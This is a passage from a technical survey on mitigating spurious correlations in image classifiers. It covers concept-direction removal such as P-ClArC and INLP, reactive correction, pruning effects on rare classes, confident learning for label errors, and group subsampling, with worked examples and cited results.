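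*OrthoEraser* (2026) reports this problem in removing harmful content from an image generator. Besides the neurons that carried this content, the researchers found "coupled" neurons with large shifts in activation that affected harmless content. Suppressing the harmful neurons directly also degraded what harmful and harmless content had in common. The researchers therefore make changes only in directions perpendicular to those of the protected content.

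### Overlapping directions

Working with directions does not solve the problem if the directions themselves overlap. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the direction of the artefact and $\mathbf{u}$ that of a useful feature, both of length 1, and let $\rho = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ be the cosine of the angle between them. Projecting out $\mathbf{v}$ turns $\mathbf{u}$ into $\mathbf{u} - \rho\mathbf{v}$, whose score along the original direction is

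$$\mathbf{u}\cdot(\mathbf{u} - \rho\mathbf{v}) = 1 - \rho^2 .$$

If the useful feature's direction $\mathbf{u}$ has a cosine of 0.6 with the removed direction $\mathbf{v}$, the feature keeps 64% of its score. With $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$, the projection leaves (0, 0.8), whose dot product with $\mathbf{u}$ is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The feature keeps 91% of its score with a cosine of 0.3, but only 19% with a cosine of 0.9.

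P-ClArC also adds back the average clean value along $\mathbf{v}$, but this does not restore the lost signal. If half of the clean pictures contain the useful feature, that average is 0.3. After the correction, pictures with the feature score 0.82 along $\mathbf{u}$ and pictures without it score 0.18, so the difference is still 0.64.

Whether predictions get worse depends on which direction the next layer reads. If it reads the useful feature along $\mathbf{u}$, it receives a weaker signal after the projection, whereas along (0, 1) it receives 0.8 both before and after. But the artefact has no effect along (0, 1), so a network that read only this direction would not have relied on the artefact.

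A different linear map can remove $\mathbf{v}$ and keep all of $\mathbf{u}$. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that any such map must stretch some activations by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This bound is 1.25 when the cosine $\rho$ is 0.6, 2.3 when it is 0.9 and 7.1 when it is 0.99. The map also amplifies any noise in the stretched direction. If the two features point in exactly the same or exactly opposite directions, no linear map can remove one and keep the other.

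One experiment used small autoencoders that compress 16 features into four numbers, with features A and B at opposite ends of one axis. Removing B's direction more than doubled the average error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046. Training only the output for B to stay near zero left the error on A unchanged, but B was still present in the compressed numbers. In a larger set of 100 such models, restoring one saved constant in the output for B raised the score for detecting B from 0.505, about the level of chance, to 0.815. Suppressing a feature at the output can therefore avoid damaging another feature on the same axis, but the suppression is easy to reverse.

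This kind of overlap can arise without anyone imposing it. When Samanta and colleagues let the autoencoders learn their own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs if the two features occurred independently, and in 48% if they appeared together as rarely as the set-up allowed. A and B cause little confusion on a shared axis if they rarely appear together. However, reducing how often they appeared together also changed how often each feature occurred, so the comparison isn't a clean test of co-occurrence.

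### Directions estimated from correlated data

Suppose a network encodes the background and the bird on two perpendicular axes, with the value 1 for water or a waterbird and −1 for land or a landbird. The two classes are the same size, and 95% of the birds in each have their usual background. Pictures with water then average (1, 0.9), and pictures with land average (−1, −0.9). If a developer subtracts one average from the other to estimate the background direction, the result is (1, 0.9), which weights the bird almost as heavily as the background. Projecting it out lowers the bird value of a waterbird on water from 1 to about 0.06. This loss is entirely due to the estimate, since the network had kept the two features separate. If the developer instead compares backgrounds within one class, the direction is (1, 0), and projecting it out leaves the bird value unchanged.

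Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that training a probe to find the direction of a concept, such as the background, does not avoid the problem. A probe would obviously use correlated features if they made it more accurate. They prove that it can use them even when they bring no gain in accuracy, under these assumptions:

- The network is fixed, and separate activations encode the concept and the task.
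- The concept's own activations are enough for a linear probe to label every training example correctly.
- On the examples closest to the boundary of that ideal probe, the task's activations also predict the concept label.
- Training maximises the probe's margin, its distance from the nearest example, and the activations are centred on zero.

Removing the direction that a probe uses to detect the background can also remove information about the bird. Suppose that one activation represents the background and a second represents the bird. Waterbirds on water have the activations (1, 1) and landbirds on water have (3, −1), while landbirds on land have (−1, −1) and waterbirds on land have (−3, 1). The background activation alone separates water from land with a margin of 1, but a probe that weights both activations equally has a margin of 1.41, so training favors it. Projecting out this probe's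 direction changes the activations for a waterbird on water to (0, 0), which erases the information about the bird. The activations for a landbird on water become (2, −2), so the background activation still indicates water.

The result also applies to iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a probe for the concept, projects its direction out of the activations, and repeats with a new probe to remove what remains detectable. The first step provably damages the task features or mixes them with the concept, and later steps cannot repair this. Each further projection usually shrinks the activations, so enough projections can erase everything in them.

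Experiments applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the concept, because its value was the same in every training example. Correct removal should not change such a classifier. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". INLP reduced its accuracy to chance whenever the concept and the label were correlated in the data used for removal. On two sets of tweets, with the writer's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60%.

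Stopping INLP early did not prevent the damage. On synthetic sentences where the concept and the label agreed 80% of the time, INLP made a classifier depend on a concept it had previously ignored. At the point where accuracy began to drop, changing the concept shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

Repeated projection causes the complete collapse, so P-ClArC, which projects once, is less at risk. The mixing in the first step is a risk whenever the direction comes from a classifier. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that all probe-based methods fail in similar ways, but their proofs cover only null-space projection and adversarial removal, in which a network and a probe train against each other.

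Pairs of pictures that differ only in the artefact help isolate its direction, since no other feature varies consistently within a pair. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) compared directions computed from such pairs and from ordinary dataset pictures with the actual change in a network's activations when the artefact was added. One test added a green box to computer-generated pictures of birds from the FunnyBirds dataset. For a ResNet18, a support vector machine trained on ordinary pictures gave a direction with an average cosine of only 0.04 to the actual change. The difference between average activations gave 0.56 with ordinary pictures and 0.82 with pairs. For reflections of light in ISIC pictures, the corresponding figures were 0.33, 0.47 and 0.62.

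Researchers have also looked for linear maps that do less damage. *LEACE* (2023) removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict a concept, while changing the activations as little as possible on average. This generally requires a map other than a perpendicular projection. But a change that is small on average can still damage an important feature. In the autoencoders with opposite features, LEACE raised the error on A almost as much as ordinary projection did.

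*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) therefore also requires the covariance between the activations and the task label to stay the same. This protects the task to the extent that its information lies in directions that vary with the label, which the paper conjectures but does not prove. When the concept and the label are strongly correlated, the direction to keep is close to the direction to remove, so the map has to stretch some activations a great deal to meet this requirement.

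### Correcting only when necessary

Even with a well-estimated direction, P-ClArC applies its correction to every picture, including the many that have no artefact. Bareeva and colleagues propose an alternative called reactive correction. The network first processes a picture normally. If a condition holds, it repeats the later layers with the artefact's direction projected out. Otherwise, the original prediction stands.

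The correction was tested under two conditions, separately and combined. Under the class condition, it runs only if the network has predicted a class associated with the artefact. This helps when a feature is spurious for one class but useful for another. A network may, for example, use the stripes of hurdles to recognise horses, but it needs stripes to recognise zebras. Under the artefact condition, the correction runs only if a linear classifier detects the artefact in the activations.

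On ISIC, the researchers corrected three artefacts: plasters, marks from a skin marker, and reflections. The table gives accuracy on clean test pictures and on pictures with an added reflection.

| Network and test pictures | Original | P-ClArC on every picture | Class condition | Artefact condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
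| ResNet18, reflection added | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 50.3% |
| VGG16, clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| VGG16, reflection added | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection added | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 63.0% |

Applying P-ClArC to every picture lowered clean accuracy by between 16 and 34 points. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell to 51.5%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. This is consistent with the network labeling nearly every lesion a common mole, the class of about half the pictures. The reactive versions avoided most of this damage.

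Their benefit on pictures with reflections was less consistent. The class condition improved all three networks by 8 to 28 points. The artefact condition improved VGG16 by 7.5 points and EfficientNet-B0 by 2, but made ResNet18 worse than with no correction.

In a ten-class version of FunnyBirds, half of the training pictures of one class contained some of ten background objects. Removing the directions for all ten objects from every picture lowered ResNet18's clean accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6%, worse than guessing. Applying the correction only when the class condition was met kept clean accuracy at 93.3%. This doesn't show that the conditional correction works, because a correction that never runs would also preserve clean accuracy.

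The two-class version was a stricter test. The researchers had added a green box to a third of the training pictures of one class and changed their labels to the other class, so the box made the networks predict the wrong bird. With the artefact condition, ResNet18's accuracy on birds with the box rose from 12.1% to 97.0%, and its clean accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. The class condition alone left clean accuracy at 40.1%, because genuine birds of the class the networks associated with the box also met the condition and lost features that overlapped with the direction of the box. On VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, no version improved accuracy on birds with the box, so the correction itself didn't work there, regardless of when it was applied.

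If a detector misses an artefact, the picture goes uncorrected and the shortcut still determines the prediction. If it wrongly flags a clean picture, the correction damages that picture just as P-ClArC would. Suppose 15 of 1,000 pictures contain a patch and the detector is right 95% of the time on pictures with and without one. It will miss about one patch and needlessly alter about 49 clean pictures, compared with all 985 if every picture were corrected.

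The detectors of Bareeva and colleagues were between 88.6% and 100% accurate on held-out pictures, with 93.4% accuracy for reflections in VGG16. Correcting every VGG16 picture raised accuracy on the reflection test from 20.1% to 56.8%, but correcting only after detection raised it to just 27.6%. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to conditions that failed to trigger when they should have. The detector may have learned to recognise natural reflections and missed many of the pasted ones, in which case its held-out accuracy was a poor guide to its accuracy on the test. Even when an artefact is correctly detected, the correction can still remove useful features from the picture.

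### Making concept directions perpendicular

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to improve the directions themselves. In CelebA, beards and neckties often occur together, so separately fitted vectors for the two concepts point in similar directions. They instead fit the vectors of all labelled concepts jointly, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I\rVert_F^2 .$$

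The first term measures how well each vector fits its own concept. The rows of $C$ are the vectors, scaled to length 1, so $CC^\top$ contains all the cosines between them. The second term penalises every cosine between two different concepts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network's weights do not change.

With suitable values of $\alpha$, the vectors became almost perpendicular and, on average, separated pictures with and without their concepts about as well as before. The effect varied by concept, and in VGG16 the vector for "pale skin" improved most while the one for "young" worsened most. When $\alpha$ was too large, the vectors were perpendicular but no longer matched their concepts.

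To measure unintended damage, the researchers trained a VGG16 to recognise blond hair after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond training pictures and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to 50% of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without. The original network did well on clean test pictures and poorly when every picture had a timestamp. P-ClArC with the ordinary vector slightly improved accuracy on pictures with timestamps but sharply reduced it on clean ones. With the perpendicular vector, accuracy was good on both sets. Heatmaps showed that the ordinary vector responded to both the timestamp and the box, whereas the perpendicular vector responded mainly to the timestamp.

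This experiment suits the method because the box and the timestamp are separate objects that the researchers made occur together. The method works less well if the network really encodes two features along overlapping directions. In the example with a cosine of 0.6, the vector perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$ is (0.8, −0.6). Projecting it out preserves the useful feature completely, but turns the artefact $\mathbf{v}$ into $0.6\,\mathbf{u}$. The artefact would then reach later layers as a weaker form of the useful feature, and some reliance on it would remain. The penalty also protects only labelled concepts. CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, but few datasets have so many.

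### Unequal harm from pruning for size

Pruning can also harm useful features when it isn't meant to remove unwanted ones. Developers often prune networks to save memory and computing time, and judge the result by average accuracy. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several pruning levels, removing the smallest-magnitude weights during training. They then tested whether accuracy on each class had changed more or less than average accuracy.

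| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

With 1,000 classes and a significance threshold of 5%, about 50 classes would pass the test by chance, so the result for 30% pruning is weak evidence of an effect. The larger numbers are hard to explain by chance. Some classes did better relative to the average, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

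They also looked for pictures on which the pruned networks' most common prediction differed from that of the unpruned networks. At 90% pruning, these made up about a tenth of the ImageNet test pictures. Unpruned networks classified only 39.8% of a sample of them correctly, so many were already difficult before pruning. In a study with 85 participants, 20% of such pictures had a wrong or inadequate label and 44% required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of other pictures in each case. Changed predictions on pictures with faulty labels therefore matter little, but those on pictures that require fine distinctions are a more serious loss.

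A similar pattern appears in medical images. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tested four pruning methods on two types of network, using chest X-rays and ISIC images of skin lesions. The X-ray training set has 44,625 images without a finding but only 88 of pneumomediastinum, a condition in which air collects in the middle of the chest. Under all four methods, performance generally fell earlier and further on rare classes than on common ones, although some classes did not follow this trend. The researchers suggest that a network learns several redundant ways to recognise a common disease and fewer for a rare one, so the same amount of pruning is more likely to remove something essential for recognising the rare disease.

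The severity varied by method. SNIP, which keeps the weights with the greatest estimated effect on the training error, preserved rare classes best. Removing the smallest weights worked well at first but led to a sudden collapse at high levels of pruning. The comparison is not entirely fair because the researchers trained the networks after pruning with SNIP but did not retrain them after removing the smallest weights.

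Some of the unequal harm may be avoidable. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) found that in small networks that detect intrusions from tables of data, most of the unequal harm came from pruning each layer separately by a fixed recipe, and a smaller part came from pruning itself. The paper does not dispute the findings on large image networks, whose first layers have thousands of weights and are often not pruned at all.

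These results make it harder to evaluate methods such as PRUSC, which removes about half of a network's weights. If the pruned network does worse on a rare class, it may have lost a cue that the class shared with the spurious feature, or it may simply have lost too many weights. Pruning another copy of the network to the same size by magnitude alone, with the same fine-tuning, would help distinguish these causes.

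## Removing mislabelled samples

The other remedy is to remove samples. Mislabelled samples are the obvious ones to remove first, because they train the network on false information about a class and can also increase its reliance on a spurious feature. They are hard to find, however. The usual methods look for labels that contradict a network's predictions, but if the network relies on a spurious feature, its predictions also contradict some correct labels.

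### How wrong labels strengthen a shortcut

If an annotator labels a landbird on water as a waterbird, the bird doesn't match the label, so a network can fit the example only by using the water or by memorising an incidental detail of the picture. If the mislabelled landbird is on land, the background doesn't match the label either, and the network can fit the example only by memorising it.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, show why even random label errors can lead a classifier to rely on the background. A classifier that uses only the bird must memorise every mislabelled example, while one that uses only the background must memorise every example whose background does not match the given label. The table gives both counts for 1,000 examples in which the background matches the true class 95% of the time.

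| Labels flipped at random | To memorise if the classifier uses the bird | To memorise if it uses the background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 30% | 300 | 320 | 20 |

Using the bird always leaves fewer exceptions, but its advantage shrinks as errors increase. For $n$ examples, a share $\alpha$ with the usual background and a share $\eta$ of wrong labels, the difference is $n(1-\alpha)(1-2\eta)$. Qiao and Low study a linear classifier with many more weights than examples. They prove that, with high probability, the solution based on the spurious feature has smaller weights overall if

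$$\lVert\mathbf{w}_c\rVert^2 - \lVert\mathbf{w}_s\rVert^2 \ge n(1-\alpha)(1-2\eta)\,C .$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_c$ contains the first solution's weights on the core feature, $\mathbf{w}_s$ contains the second solution's weights on the spurious feature, and $C$ is the average amount that memorising one example adds to the size of the weights. Standard training tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. Label errors lower the right-hand side, making the spurious solution more likely, while more data raises that side.

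In a simulation, a classifier trained on correct labels classified even the minority groups almost perfectly. Label errors hurt its performance much more on those groups than on the majority. With real images, flipping 10% of the labels lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. These figures do not show how much of the loss came from greater reliance on unwanted features, since wrong labels also make the classes harder to learn. Qiao and Low doubt that their condition always holds in practice. In CelebA, for example, gender may be harder to learn than hair colour.

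Random label errors can reduce reliance on unwanted features if they keep changing during training. *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports less bias after flipping labels at random and redrawing the flips for every batch. Each example then has its correct label most of the time, so the network has no fixed wrong label to memorise. This probably explains why changing errors have the opposite effect to fixed ones.

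### Errors that follow a visible feature

Random labelling errors weaken the correlation between every feature and the label, but errors that depend on a visible feature can strengthen that feature's correlation. For example, a dataset might contain 500 pictures of landbirds, 25 of them on water, and 500 pictures of waterbirds, 25 of them on land. If annotators mislabel 15 of the landbirds on water, the share of water pictures labelled "waterbird" rises from 95% to 98%, although only 1.5% of all labels are wrong. The same number of errors spread at random would lower that share to about 94%.

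Such errors can also create a correlation where none existed. If half the cows and half the camels in a balanced dataset stand on sand, sand does not predict the class. If hurried annotators then label a fifth of the cows on sand as camels, 60% of the pictures with sand are labelled "camel".

Label problems in ImageNet often come from pictures that show several objects but have only one label. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) describes how one spurious feature can correlate with several classes, so that a network predicts a class other than the labelled one. In classes where strong spurious cues lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, 42% of the pictures with the strongest cues contained multiple objects. In many of these pictures, the label names an object that is present, so it is incomplete rather than wrong.

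### Confident learning step by step

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) finds suspicious labels by comparing them with a network's predictions. It doesn't need any labels already known to be correct.

1. Split the pictures into four parts. Train a network on three of them, use it to predict the fourth, and repeat until every picture has a prediction from a network that did not train on it. A network that had trained on a picture might simply have memorised its wrong label.
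2. Compute a threshold for each class. The threshold for "camel" is the average probability of "camel" over all pictures with that label:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat{p}(j\mid x) ,$$

where $X_j$ contains the pictures labelled $j$ and $\hat{p}(j\mid x)$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. Separate thresholds allow for networks that are more confident about some classes than others.

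3. Build a table with a row for each given label and a column for each estimated label. A picture's estimated label is the class whose probability reaches its threshold. If several classes do, the most probable one counts, and if none does, the picture stays out of the table. A picture labelled "cow" with the estimated label "camel" is a suspected error.
4. Remove the suspected errors. One variant removes everything off the table's diagonal. Another uses the table only to estimate how many labels are wrong in each class, then removes that many pictures, starting with those whose given label has the lowest probability.
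5. Train a new network on the remaining pictures, giving more weight to classes that lost many. If the table implies 1,000 real cows, of which 900 have the right label, each remaining cow counts 1,000/900 ≈ 1.11 times.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. An image of a leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but the chance of each label is the same for every leopard image. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and some further conditions, the table identifies all the wrong labels and no others. This holds even if the predicted probabilities are inaccurate, as long as each one falls on the correct side of its threshold.

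### Evidence from training sets and test sets

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and compared training on all the data with training after removing every sample off the diagonal. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, removal raised test accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1%. With 40% wrong, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 86.7%, but with 70% wrong, only from 27.0% to 32.4%.

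These gains came despite many false alarms. At 20% errors, the method found 86% of the wrong labels, but only 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. In a training set of 50,000 pictures, this means deleting about 8,600 mislabelled pictures and 4,200 correctly labelled ones. The average accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not show whether losing those correctly labelled pictures lowered accuracy on a small group.

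The researchers checked 500 flagged pictures from ImageNet, to which no errors had been added, and found a real problem in 58%, such as multiple objects or overlapping class definitions. Removing all the flagged pictures shrank the training set by about 10% and moderately improved accuracy. On a million Amazon reviews, removing flagged reviews raised accuracy from 84.4% to 90.1% after 50 passes through the data. But the researchers had filled about a quarter of this sample with reviews that their own methods had flagged, so the gain is weak evidence of how well removal works on ordinary review data.

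Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used the same method to audit ten widely used datasets. They selected flagged examples for five online workers each to check, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The true rate may be higher because nobody checked the examples the method had not flagged.

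| Dataset | Flagged | Errors confirmed | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| AudioSet | 307 | 275 | 90% |

Across the ten datasets, workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags. The false alarms included an aeroplane photographed from inside the cockpit and a close-up of part of a sewing machine. Both were correctly labelled but unusual examples of their class.

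A newer method, from *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), also works on a network that has already memorised its wrong labels. The researchers look at which weights an example would change in further training, and flag the example if this pattern fits better after they swap its label for the closest other class. Removing the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.6 points on average, while removing the same number of random examples changed it by no more than two points. Confident learning achieved about the same gain but required training four more networks. These experiments measured overall accuracy, so they don't show what happens to the groups that contradict a spurious feature.

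### The cow on sand

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. A network trained on it relies mainly on the background. For a correctly labelled picture of a cow on sand, it gives "camel" a probability of 0.90 and "cow" 0.10. The thresholds are 0.85 for camel and 0.80 for cow. Only the probability of "camel" exceeds its threshold, so the method enters the picture in the table as a camel mislabelled "cow" and deletes it.

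If the method deletes 40 of the 50 cows on sand, the share of camels among the pictures with sand rises from 95% to 99%. Learning to recognise the animal then improves the next network's training accuracy even less. Predicting each picture's label with a network that did not train on that picture does not prevent this, because all four networks learned from data with the same correlation.

The method also misses wrong labels that agree with the shortcut. If an annotator has labelled an image of a cow on sand "camel", the network again predicts "camel" with a probability of 0.90, so the method accepts the label. It therefore deletes the correctly labelled image and keeps the mislabelled one. In the proof's terms, the probabilities for both images fall on the wrong side of their thresholds.

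Removing flagged samples can cause this kind of damage even when most of the flags are correct. The Waterbirds training set has about 3,500 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, about 350 landbirds on land are labelled "waterbird", and about 50 waterbirds on land are labelled correctly. If the network classifies by background, all 400 appear to be mislabelled landbirds. Deleting them would be right 87% of the time, but would remove every correctly labelled waterbird on land.

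Group labels can help avoid this problem. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) trains a separate classifier and sets separate thresholds for each group of people. For the cow and camel pictures, this would mean training one network only on pictures with sand and another only on pictures with grass. The background is the same within each set, so neither network could use it to tell cows from camels. But the sand network would have only 50 cows to learn from, and its predictions might be too poor to reveal wrong labels.

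### Label errors and differences between groups

In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped labels at random and measured the effect on the largest and smallest demographic groups in several datasets, including census records and online comments. Their main measure was calibration error. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

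In the first experiment, the classifier stayed fixed and only the test labels changed. On one income-prediction task, making 10% of the test labels wrong changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%. The smallest group was affected more than the largest in every dataset. Wrong test labels can therefore make a classifier look less fair, or fairer, than it is.

When Adebayo and colleagues changed the training labels instead, the smallest group was again affected more, and mislabelling 5% of examples was sometimes enough to cause a significant change. They suggest that a large group still has enough correctly labelled examples to show the pattern, while a small group may not. Training methods designed to tolerate label errors did not remove the difference. In a version of CIFAR-10 with a 30% minority, these methods kept calibration stable for the majority until about a quarter of the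 labels were wrong, but calibration for the minority was sensitive to much lower error rates.

Adebayo and colleagues also propose choosing which labels to check by their effect on a group. For each training example, they estimate how much a change in its label would alter the group's calibration error:

$$-\nabla_\theta G(S)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_y\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z) .$$

Here $G(S)$ is the calibration error on a set $S$ of test examples from the group, $\ell(z)$ is the loss on the training example $z$, $y$ is its label, and $\theta$ is the classifier's weights. The matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the training loss converts the change in the label into a change in the weights. The 50 highest-ranked examples included 10–40% more wrong labels than the baselines found, while ranking by training loss was ineffective. The researchers then mislabelled 20% of the training data, flipped the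 labels of the top-ranked 20%, and trained a simple linear classifier for one more pass. Calibration improved for every group, and most for the smallest.

This is encouraging, but the errors were random and each task had only two classes. The ranking also needs a test set with correct labels for each group, because the formula would otherwise favour changes that reproduce the test set's errors.

### Tests with label errors and spurious features together

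In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026), Jo, Kim and colleagues flipped training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA, first at random and then only in the minority groups. One method they tested was kNN-RAD, from *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024). It corrects each label using examples with similar features and then retrains the last layer. Their own method, POTER, gives each training example a weight and leaves the labels unchanged.

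| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Group DRO | kNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 90.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 10% of all labels flipped | 72.9% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| 30% of all labels flipped | 52.2% | 68.9% | 85.3% |
| 60% of minority labels flipped | | 7.5% | 78.3% |

Group DRO focuses on groups with high error, and mislabelled examples raise the error without adding useful information. Correcting labels from neighbours helped with random errors but failed when most labels in a minority group were wrong. The neighbours of a waterbird on land are then mostly mislabelled waterbirds on land and correctly labelled landbirds on land, all labelled "landbird". With only 10% of minority labels flipped, kNN-RAD reached 88.1% on Waterbirds. On CelebA it fell less over the same range of label noise, from 79.4% to 63.7%.

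POTER gives a training example a high weight if its features are close to those of correctly labelled validation examples, chosen mainly from the minority groups of its labelled class. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" is far from the real waterbirds on land, so it gets a low weight, as does a typical waterbird on open water. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), which also uses a trusted set with group labels, almost all mislabelled minority examples got a weight close to zero, while most correctly labelled ones got more weight than examples from other groups.

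Both methods separate the mislabelled landbirds from the real waterbirds by using outside information, which confident learning lacks. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that POTER depends on a representative validation set, and leave open what happens if a group is missing from it.

### Deletion, relabelling and human review

If a flagged label is wrong, correcting it is better than deleting the picture. A cow on sand mislabelled "camel" becomes a useful counterexample once someone relabels it "cow". But automatic relabelling does more harm than deletion when the original label was correct. Relabelling 40 real cows on sand as camels raises the share of "camel" labels on sand to 99%, as deleting them would, but it also adds 40 cow-shaped "camels", which train the network to rely less on the animal's shape.

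In *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024), deletion and relabelling reduced the error by about the same amount on a dataset with 30% of its labels wrong. About half of the examples selected for relabelling in each round already had correct labels. The replacement label can also be wrong. The method of Li, Fan and colleagues proposed the true class for a mislabelled picture in a median of 73% of cases across 19 settings, and in 39% of cases in the worst setting.

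Deleting or relabelling suspect samples does not always help. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) applied three detectors of mislabelled samples to records of 870,514 apps. All three flagged 7,598 of these apps, and neither deleting them nor flipping their labels improved predictions. Deleting the larger set flagged by one detector lowered the AUC by 0.023 from about 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this drop to the loss of useful information. It also notes that the test labels came from the same process as the training labels and contain the same errors, so the test might not have shown a real improvement.

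Human review catches most false alarms. *The Re-Label Method For Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) keeps each disputed example in the training set and sends it back to a person, who sees both the old label and the network's prediction. In the 2021 audit, reviewers rejected 2,524 of the 5,440 flags on ImageNet. Automatic deletion would have removed those examples. Reviewing only flagged examples often cut the number to check by as much as 90%. Some corrections were wrong even when all five reviewers agreed.

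A reviewer would recognise a correctly labelled cow on sand and keep its label. But the method does not flag a cow on sand mislabelled "camel", because the network also predicts "camel". To find such errors, reviewers also have to check a sample of the unflagged pictures, especially those with the suspected spurious feature.

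## Removing confounded samples

Confounded samples, such as waterbirds on water, usually have correct labels, so checking labels does not find them. Developers have to choose what to delete by group or by estimating how much harm each sample does. Each deletion also removes a correct example of the core feature.

### Balancing groups by discarding samples

The simplest method is group subsampling, which requires a group label for every training sample. Developers keep the smallest group whole and randomly cut the others to the same size. This reduces the Waterbirds training set from 4,795 images to 224, with 56 in each group. Half of each class then appears on each background, so the background no longer helps to predict the label.

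*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Idrissi and colleagues that more sophisticated methods have no clear advantage over training on a balanced subset. In a comparison of methods in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024), training on the balanced subset raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% to 85.5% on Waterbirds and from 45.9% to 88.3% for hair colour on CelebA. On MultiNLI, where negation words are a spurious sign that two sentences contradict each other, worst-group accuracy rose only from 67.2% to 67.8%. Average accuracy across the MultiNLI groups fell from 80.9% to 73.6%, so the discarded samples had been useful for that dataset.

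### Why less data can mean fewer errors in the worst group

Learning theory usually predicts that error falls as the training set grows. Its standard bounds cover the worst classifier that fits the training data. More classifiers fit a smaller dataset, so discarding samples can only make these bounds worse. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore study a single classifier, the linear one with the largest margin between the classes. Ordinary training with the logistic loss converges to this classifier if a straight boundary can separate the classes in the training data.

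The boundary lies halfway between the closest samples of the two classes, so only extreme samples determine its position, and a larger class tends to have more extreme ones. Suppose a single number describes each bird. Landbirds are normally distributed around −3.5 and waterbirds around 3.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 10,000 landbirds will typically lie about 3.9 above their average, at 0.4. The lowest of 100 waterbirds will lie about 2.5 below theirs, at 1.0. The boundary is then at 0.7, and about 0.26% of new waterbirds fall on the wrong side. If a developer discards all but 100 landbirds, the extremes are at −1.0 and 1.0, the boundary moves to 0, and the error on waterbirds falls to about 0.02%.

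When groups within a class differ in size, the same effect tilts the boundary towards the spurious feature. Let $p$ be the size of each majority group and $m$ that of each minority group. Let $X(n)$ be the distance that the most extreme of $n$ samples typically reaches from the centre of its group, and let the spurious feature move that centre by $\boldsymbol{\psi}$ in one direction or the other. Apart from small correction terms, the condition for failure is

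$$X(p) - X(m) \ge 2\lVert\boldsymbol{\psi}\rVert .$$

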